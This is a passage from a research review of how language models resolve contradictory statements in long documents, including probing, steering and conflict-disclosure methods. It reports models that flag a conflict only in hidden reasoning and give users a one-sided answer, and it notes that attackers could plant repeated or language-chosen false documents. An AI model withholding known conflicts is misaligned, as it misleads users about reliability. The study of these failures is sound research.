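Östling and Kurfalı used minimal reasoning because they wanted to compare different kinds of models and because retrieval systems usually have little computing time per question. They warn that their findings may not hold for the best models at full reasoning effort. Running GPT-5.2 on the same haystacks at several levels of effort, without restricting its answers to a name, would test this.

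The available evidence on reasoning comes from other tasks. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave 16 open models chains of logical premises, some of which contradicted one another. Five models trained to follow instructions detected no contradictions, and two larger ones failed almost completely. Some of the models that failed could follow long chains without trouble when the premises were consistent. Models trained to reason did better, though none reached 95%, and even the larger ones were far from reliable. Because the comparison is between different models, it doesn't show how more reasoning would affect any one of them.

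A model can also mention a conflict in its reasoning but not in its response. Luo and colleagues gave five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents that contradicted the models' knowledge, and asked for a justification of two to four sentences before each answer. Only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict, and GPT-5.4 did so most often. Google's Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the justification. Since chat programs often hide the reasoning, a user might never see those remarks. Claude flagged far more conflicts in the justification than in its reasoning.

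In every model, responses that flagged the conflict were more likely to keep the correct answer. This is only an association, and some responses from Gemini and Qwen noted the problem but still adopted the document's false claim. More plausible material misled the models more. They were misled most often on psychology questions, where they also flagged conflicts least.

Luo and colleagues then embedded the false documents in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. Sonnet 5 tended to refuse the riskier tasks, while GPT-5.4 usually did the work but corrected the false claim more often than the other models. Either response can alert the user, but a test that only records which answer a model chose would not capture it.

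One of the two versions in these tests contradicts the model's own knowledge, which could help the model notice the conflict. The model has no such knowledge about the singer of Cinderfax and has to compare one sentence with another. The rate of one third shows that recent models can leave a conflict out of an answer even when they have several sentences in which to mention it, but because of this difference it is not an estimate for conflicting needles.

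### Getting models to disclose conflicts

The simplest method is to ask the model to report any conflict. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 0.8B, two documents with incompatible answers and told it to describe any conflict before answering. It did so in 35.3% of 1,500 cases. In 22.4% it also declined to choose a side, and in the rest of the 35.3% it mentioned the conflict but still favored one document. In one case where it didn't mention the conflict, one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989, and the model answered 1989. A model of this size may be unable to follow such an instruction reliably, so larger models could do much better.

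Assefa and Cho then tried steering, which means changing a model's internal state while it runs. At each layer of the model, a long list of numbers represents the text so far. They calculated the average difference in these numbers between answers that disclosed a conflict and answers that did not, then added that difference while the model was preparing its reply. They tested this on 109 cases in which the instruction alone had failed. The strongest version, which also pushed the model away from one-sided answers, produced a disclosure in 46 cases, while 56 answers remained one-sided. All 109 cases contained a real conflict, so the test did not measure how often steering would make the model report a conflict between documents that agree.

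Yang and colleagues also used steering, but to make models draw more evenly on all the evidence. They averaged the model's internal states from reading each piece of evidence separately, then shifted its state toward that average when it read all the pieces together. This produced more balanced summaries and more accurate answers. A balanced summary is likely to include both sides of a dispute, though it may not say outright that they disagree.

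Another approach is to make disclosure part of the answer's format. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) has the model give the answer found in the context, the answer it learned in training, and whether the two conflict. When the short answer shown to the user was wrong, this format flagged a conflict in 49.7% of cases with a Qwen model and 38.3% with a Llama model. The short answer alone would have given no warning. The same approach could apply to conflicts between two documents. Schuster and colleagues cite work by Shaier and colleagues (2024) that teaches models to give every possible answer with its source, which would show the user both versions even if the model didn't point out the conflict.

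The results of tests of whether models report conflicts also depend on how much the prompt lets them write. *ConflictScore* (2026) includes one prompt for a short report, another that adds a request to hedge and acknowledge conflicts, and a third for multiple-choice questions. The third allows only a letter as the answer, so a model could not mention a conflict even if it noticed one.

Training a model to report conflicts requires a score that rewards doing so, and *EnterpriseRAG* has a simple one. If a memo gives October 28 as the date of an event and a website says the event has moved to October 29, an answer that gives only October 28 scores 0 and one that reports both dates scores 1. This rule could penalize a model that sensibly gives only the new date.

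*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) covers models that grade the answers of search agents. These grades can serve as rewards in training. The grading instructions separate direct contradictions from cases where one source is just more detailed than another, which guards against agents that report a conflict whenever two sources use different words. The instructions also give credit for a conflict mentioned in either the agent's reasoning or its answer, but a user who sees only the answer would miss a conflict mentioned only in the reasoning.

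Even a visible warning helps only if people read it and act on it. *Don't Pick a Winner* acknowledges that its results cannot show whether people do, because the researchers did not test the format with users.

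## What a chosen answer shows and does not show

Suppose a text names two different singers for the band Cinderfax, and a model answers with one of them. The answer alone does not show why the model gave that name. The model may have found only that statement, or it may have found both and chosen between them by something irrelevant, such as their order. It may have treated one statement as better supported. Or the question may have asked for a single name, so the model could not give both.

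These explanations can be true together because they explain different things. The format of the question can explain why the model gives only one name and leaves out the disagreement, while a tie-break or a difference in support can explain which name it gives. An experimenter can separate them by changing one thing and asking again.

| Explanation | Change to make | Result that would support it |
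|---|---|---|
| The model found only one statement | Delete the statement it chose | It gives neither name |
| It broke a tie by an irrelevant property | Swap that property between the statements | The answer follows the property |
| It treated one statement as better supported | Give the other statement an independent record, or only a copy of itself | The record changes the answer and the copy does not |
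| The question allowed only one name | Allow a longer answer | It gives both names |

The test for a failed search has a weakness, because a model may find a statement when it appears alone but miss it when the text also contains a conflicting one. Asking the model to list every name in the text would check this with both statements present, but the question also hints that there is more than one name.

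The news experiment by Östling and Kurfalı allows most of these checks for GPT-5-mini. Suppose 25,000 words of news include an English article that names Delcroft as the singer and a Russian article that names Quellman. The user asks in English, and the model answers "Delcroft".

The model probably didn't fail to find the Russian statement, because it scored perfectly on the Russian controls. It could also find that statement when a conflicting one was present, since it often chose the Russian statement when the question was in Russian. It may still miss the Russian statement only when the question and the conflicting statement are both in English.

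A difference in support is also a poor explanation. A reader might trust an English article more on American news, but the language of the question has no bearing on who sang for Cinderfax. Yet the Russian statement was almost never chosen when the question was in any language other than Russian. The swapped pairs suggest that language broke a tie, since the English statement was chosen over the Russian one in nearly every decided trial.

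The second name may be missing because the prompt asked for only the full name. The reported tests without that instruction used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano. The choice between the two names therefore most likely depended on language, and the instruction may have hidden the disagreement.

### Three hypotheses about the inside of the model

Such tests examine only the model's inputs and outputs. In his 2026 talk, Kurfalı proposed examining the model's internals and offered three hypotheses about why the conflict does not appear in the answer. The model may never represent the conflict, it may represent the conflict early and lose it later, or it may represent the conflict but repetition, position, wording or language may override it.

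"Early" and "later" refer to the model's layers, which process the text one after another. One method Kurfalı proposes is probing, which means training a simple classifier, like the one Guo and colleagues used for outdated values, on the model's internal state at each layer. For Xaltruvia, the classifier would learn to distinguish texts that give several capitals from texts that give one. If it fails at every layer, the model may never represent the conflict. If it works in the middle layers but not in the last ones, the model may lose the information about the conflict. If it works through the last layer and the model still gives one capital without comment, something probably overrides that information.

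Yang and colleagues ran probes of this kind on real contradictions between passages. In the middle-to-late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the classifiers distinguished conflicting from consistent texts with an AUC above 0.85 for most kinds of conflict. (The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random conflicting text above a random consistent one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The signal appeared earliest for conflicts between dates and conflicts involving people who share a name. For differences of opinion, it peaked in the middle layers and then declined, which is more consistent with later layers losing information about the conflict.

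A probe's high accuracy can come partly from surface features of the text. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used probes to predict which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 97%, but surface features of the prompts alone gave about 80%. The paper argues that researchers should compare a probe's accuracy with that 80% rather than with chance. Length is one such surface feature for Yang and colleagues' classifiers, because the consistent texts were shorter.

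Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, traced a contradiction through the models' layers in more detail. The models had to work out a hidden arithmetic operation from examples such as "3 ? 2 = 5" and apply it to new numbers. One example followed a different operation, as in "3 ? 2 = 6". Accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points across the study's two tasks, and the losses persisted when seven out of eight examples were consistent. When the conflicting example changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the wrong answer followed the conflicting operation 81% of the time.

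Probes could read both operations from the early and middle layers. The researchers then used the logit lens, which turns the numbers in earlier layers into word probabilities by applying the model's final step to them. Neither operation had a noticeable probability until the late layers. In the last layer shown, the right operation had a probability of 0.39 and the odd one 0.22. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, improved performance by more than 10%.

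These results fit the hypothesis that something overrides the conflict, because the model represents both operations before choosing one. But a model can represent two operations, or two capitals, without representing that they are incompatible. The task also has a right answer, which most of the examples support, so the results may not apply to conflicts without one. They also may not apply to larger models, since the largest one tested had 8 billion parameters.

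The late decision also appears in tasks without contradictions within a text. Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens on conflicts between a text and a model's memory, and found that the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. Sainath, in *When Long Contexts Break Logic*, used texts that contained logical premises among irrelevant material, with no contradictions. Evidence had almost no influence on yes-or-no answers in the early layers, and its influence rose sharply in the late ones.

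Sainath's main contribution is a way to separate a model's use of evidence from a bias in its final decision. A control prompt keeps the format and length of the original but removes the content of the evidence. If the model leans toward "yes" on the control, the experimenter can subtract that bias. Many apparent failures of logic turned out to be biased decisions, and simple corrections raised accuracy to 83–93% on several logical rules. The size of the correction depended on where the evidence appeared in the text.

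Kurfalı and Östling don't report this control for conflicting needles, but they could run it by removing the three statements from a haystack and measuring the probability of each name. If Zequarith already had the lowest probability, part of the bias against it would exist before the model read any statement about it.

### Competition for attention

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tests whether contradictions or length alone make statements hard to retrieve. Each text contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model has to complete a sentence about the river's code. The rest of the text is either neutral, such as random words, or consists of similar statements about randomly chosen nouns. By chance, some of these statements give the river a different code.

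This design separates the effect of contradiction from the effect of similarity, which the Xaltruvia and news experiments cannot do. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were 97% to 100% accurate when no other statement gave the river a code. When at least one other statement gave it a contradictory code, accuracy was 25% to 52%. Similar statements about other nouns did little to lower accuracy. The models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

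"Accuracy" is a misleading word here, however, because nothing in the text marks 4821 as the right code. A model that chose evenly between two codes would score 50%. Liu also measured the loss, the natural logarithm of the factor by which the rival statements reduced the probability of 4821. With one rival, the average loss in Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.37. Suppose the model was almost certain of 4821 without the rival, and with it gave one code 93% and the other 7%, favoring each code equally often. The average loss would then be

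½ × [−ln(0.93) − ln(0.07)] ≈ 1.37

We would therefore expect the measured loss from a model that finds both codes and strongly favors one, for whatever reason, so the loss is not evidence that the model failed to find 4821.

Liu also recorded how much attention eight heads gave to the statement about 4821. Across the five models, this attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, while the length of the text explained 2% to 8%. Liu calls the evidence predictive and not causal, because the experiment did not change the attention. Guo and colleagues changed the attention in their study of outdated values, and the answers changed too. Attention probably helps to decide between conflicting statements, but a model that attends to both codes has not necessarily detected that they contradict each other.

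Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, studied only distracting text. One passage contained the answer, and a language model had checked that the related passages did not. At 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell steeply when related passages replaced the first 10% of the filler, and much less as they replaced more. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, the first 10% caused 58% of the total drop.

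The researchers explain this with the formula for attention. If a proportion p of the surrounding text consists of related passages, the share of attention left for the right passage is

α(p) = 1 / [1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c]

where a is the pull of the filler if it made up all the surrounding text, b is the same for related passages, and c is the pull of everything else, such as the question. In Llama-3.1-8B, b was about 340 times a. At p = 0.1, the related passages therefore account for 34 / (34 + 0.9), or about 97%, of the surrounding text's pull.

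This experiment is relevant to failed searches, since a statement can receive little attention even when nothing contradicts it. It can't show how a model chooses between two answers, because the texts contain only one. It also shows a limit of explanations based on attention. When Gao and colleagues sharpened the model's attention, which should have favored the right passage, accuracy fell. They think the change disrupted a model trained with the normal setting.

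### Testing causes by changing the model

Activation patching, another method on Kurfalı's list, tests causes more directly. The experimenter runs a model on two inputs that lead to different answers, saves the internal state of one component from the first run, and inserts it at the same point in the second. If the answer changes, that component carried information that helped to determine it. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) did this with pictures that contradict a model's general knowledge. Both runs used the same picture, but one prompt directed the model to the picture and the other to its general knowledge. The researchers then inserted states from each run into the other at the last token before the answer.

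Patching needs a clean internal state to copy from, which can be hard to find when statements conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studies models whose training data included contradictory biographies of the same people. Such a model may have no clean state for either version, so the paper takes the states from a second model trained only on consistent biographies.

Conflicting needles should be easier to study, because an experimenter can also give the same model a consistent text. In the news controls, for instance, both statements name the same person. Inserting the model's internal states from a run on a consistent text into a run on a conflicting text, layer by layer, could show where the model chooses the name. Kurfalı lists this as future work.

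An intervention can also seem to repair a model when it has only pushed the model toward a particular answer. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a small Llama model that had to say whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model never answered "contradiction", even for "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice". Adding a fixed direction to its internal state raised its accuracy on contradictions to 100%. On problems the model already solved, the same change lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called valid conclusions contradictions.

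The steering results of Yang and colleagues also need cautious interpretation. They steered Llama-3.1-8B toward a balanced use of the evidence, and its accuracy on conflicts between dated statements rose from 19.5% to 38.7%. They regard such gains as causal support for their claim that the model's internal state favors the first passage. But a simpler method, which only makes a model rely more on its context, reached 34.7%. Most of the gain on those questions may therefore come from greater reliance on context rather than from balance.

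The hypothesis that models never represent the conflict looks weak for short texts, because the probes distinguish conflicting from consistent texts and GPT-5.2 often gave both names when the prompt allowed it. The hypothesis may still be right for long texts. GPT-5-nano almost never gave both names at 25,000 words, even without the restrictive instruction, and none of these probing studies used conflicting statements so far apart.

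### Is it a mistake to follow repetition or order?

Independent reports of the same claim are evidence for it, so favoring a repeated statement is not necessarily a bias. Suppose two singers, Delcroft and Quellman, are equally likely to be the correct answer, and each reporter is right 70% of the time. If five reporters independently name Delcroft and one names Quellman, the odds for Delcroft are (0.7 / 0.3)⁴, or about 30 to one. If four of those five copied the fifth, each singer has only one independent report, and the odds are even.

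Repetition can be informative even within one document. An author who gives a town's revenue as $32 million in five places and $38 million in one has probably mistyped the $38 million figure, since the same slip is unlikely to happen five times. This reasoning works only if the author wrote or checked the figure each time, not if a program pasted it.

The Xaltruvia texts give little reason to treat the copies as separate evidence, since they appear in a single article with no sign of different authors. The models' choices also don't fit a simple count of independent reports. If each copy were an equally good independent report, each additional copy would multiply the odds by the same factor. The second copy multiplied them by 26.42 in Llama-3.1-8B, so five copies should multiply them by 26.42⁴, or nearly 490,000, compared with one. The measured odds ratio was 63.05. The comparison is rough,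 because these ratios describe how often a statement wins, not how confident the model is.

Schuster and colleagues provide better evidence that models overvalue copies. Their models responded far more to a reprinted table than to a second named user, whereas a reader counting separate sources would respond more to the second user.

Whether a model should prefer the latest statement depends on what the order means. In a conversation or a log, a later statement usually replaces an earlier one, so a model is usually right to follow the latest value. Later news reports may also correct earlier ones. But a RAG system may sort passages by relevance, and Östling and Kurfalı shuffled their articles, so the last statement in a text may not be the newest, and without dates a model can't reliably tell from position which one is.

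Qwen2.5-32B generated conflicting explanations, recency for one arrangement of a document and repetition for another. Each reason is defensible in some documents, but neither arrangement contained dates or sources, so the text supported neither reason.

When conflicting statements about an invented fact have no date or source, no choice between them is worse than another. A user who insists on one capital for Xaltruvia loses nothing if the model follows the majority. Training may even have taught models to do this because repeated claims are more often true, though these experiments don't test that. Kurfalı and Östling object most to the model not mentioning the conflict, since a confident single answer may create "a false impression of reliability". That criticism applies even if following the majority is sensible.

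A harmless tie-break also becomes a weakness when someone can control the documents. Copies are very easy to make. Östling and Kurfalı acknowledge that people spreading disinformation could use their findings to choose the language in which a false claim is most likely to appear in the model's answer. They published anyway, arguing that countermeasures will be developed only if people pay attention to the problem.

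### From invented facts to real documents

*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) found that Google Search can retrieve conflicting passages for as many as 25% of unambiguous questions. Experiments that give models conflicting passages are therefore realistic, but it is less certain that models resolve real conflicts in the same way.

When a test uses real entities, the model's prior knowledge can affect its answers. In *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent*, GPT-4 Turbo scored 68.2% when recalling a statement about San Francisco and 93.7% when recalling one about an invented place, Thornfield Hollow. The paper attributes the lower score to what the model already knew about San Francisco. The model is old and the two statements differ in other ways, but the result suggests that tests with invented facts can overstate how well a model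 retrieves statements about familiar subjects. Kurfalı and Östling respond to doubts about invented names with a Eurovision test that uses real countries, but in that test the repeated statements did not contradict a fact the model remembered.

The needles are also unusually simple. For example, a single sentence gives a country's capital as either Dralveth or Fyrundell. Kurfalı acknowledges that the work so far deals mainly with direct, categorical conflicts. Real documents often disagree only partly. In the dataset of Yang and colleagues, two diagnoses may both be correct because one names a general syndrome and the other the specific germ. Two passages may also describe different people with the same name. In such cases, a score that records which statement the model chose would be meaningless, since a good answer explains how both can be true.

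For these conflicts, Yang and colleagues measured how much each passage contributed to the answer. They used a separate small model to estimate how much less probable the answer became when they removed that passage. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the approximate share each passage would have if all contributed equally.

| Conflict | Share of the first passage | Equal share |
|---|---|---|
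| Different people with the same name | 69.0% | 34% |
| Different levels of detail | 38.4% | 19% |
| Differences of opinion | 35.0% | 22% |

Shuffling the passages did not remove the advantage of the first one. In the Xaltruvia experiment, however, the last statement often did best when it was near the question and apart from the statements it conflicted with. Findings about position in one kind of conflict evidently do not apply to another.

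Models also have more trouble finding shorter needles, according to *Hidden in the Haystack* (2025). A real document might spend several paragraphs on a disputed fact, which would make both versions easier to find than two passing mentions of a singer.

Most of the models are small. Östling and Kurfalı note that the majority of theirs had 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the open models in the Xaltruvia experiment had at most 70 billion. Neither experiment includes the strongest models of late 2026. Larger models may still have trouble, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved only 68.0% and 61.9% of the conflicts between dated statements in tests by Yang and colleagues, even though the dates should have determined the answer. But results from small models don't show how often a current leading model would fail to mention the two conflicting capitals.

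Östling and Kurfalı base their caution about minimal reasoning partly on a safety study by Fu and colleagues (2026), in which models that reasoned longer were more likely to recognize harmful intent. Recognizing a contradiction is a different task, so this is only a hint. Östling and Kurfalı guess that their results arise because developers have neglected conflicting information when training models to answer questions. If so, different training could change the results even if the models stayed the same size.

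A measured tendency may also depend on the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the wording of a question and irrelevant text both had large effects. Placing 128 tokens about plant cells between a false statement and the question raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B followed the false statement from 29% to 93%, but lowered the rate by up to 28 points in Qwen3 models and 39 points in Ministral-3 models. They conclude that the balance between memory and context is "not a stable, model-level property". They studied conflicts involving memory, but the warning applies equally to a preference measured with one prompt template.

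Kurfalı describes the preferences for certain names as stable and specific to each model. His experiments with Östling partly support the idea that preferences in general are stable. The advantage of repeated statements held in all four versions of the experiment, but some position preferences did not. When the needles were together at the start, Gemma-2-9b had no clear preference between first and second place in three versions, but it strongly disfavored second place in the version about currency and football (odds ratio 0.12).

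Kurfalı and Östling asked for answers in the same way in all four versions. To test stability, they fitted a separate regression to each version and compared the odds ratios. A stricter test would estimate a model's preferences from one set of names, articles and wordings, then check how well those estimates predict its choices with another set.
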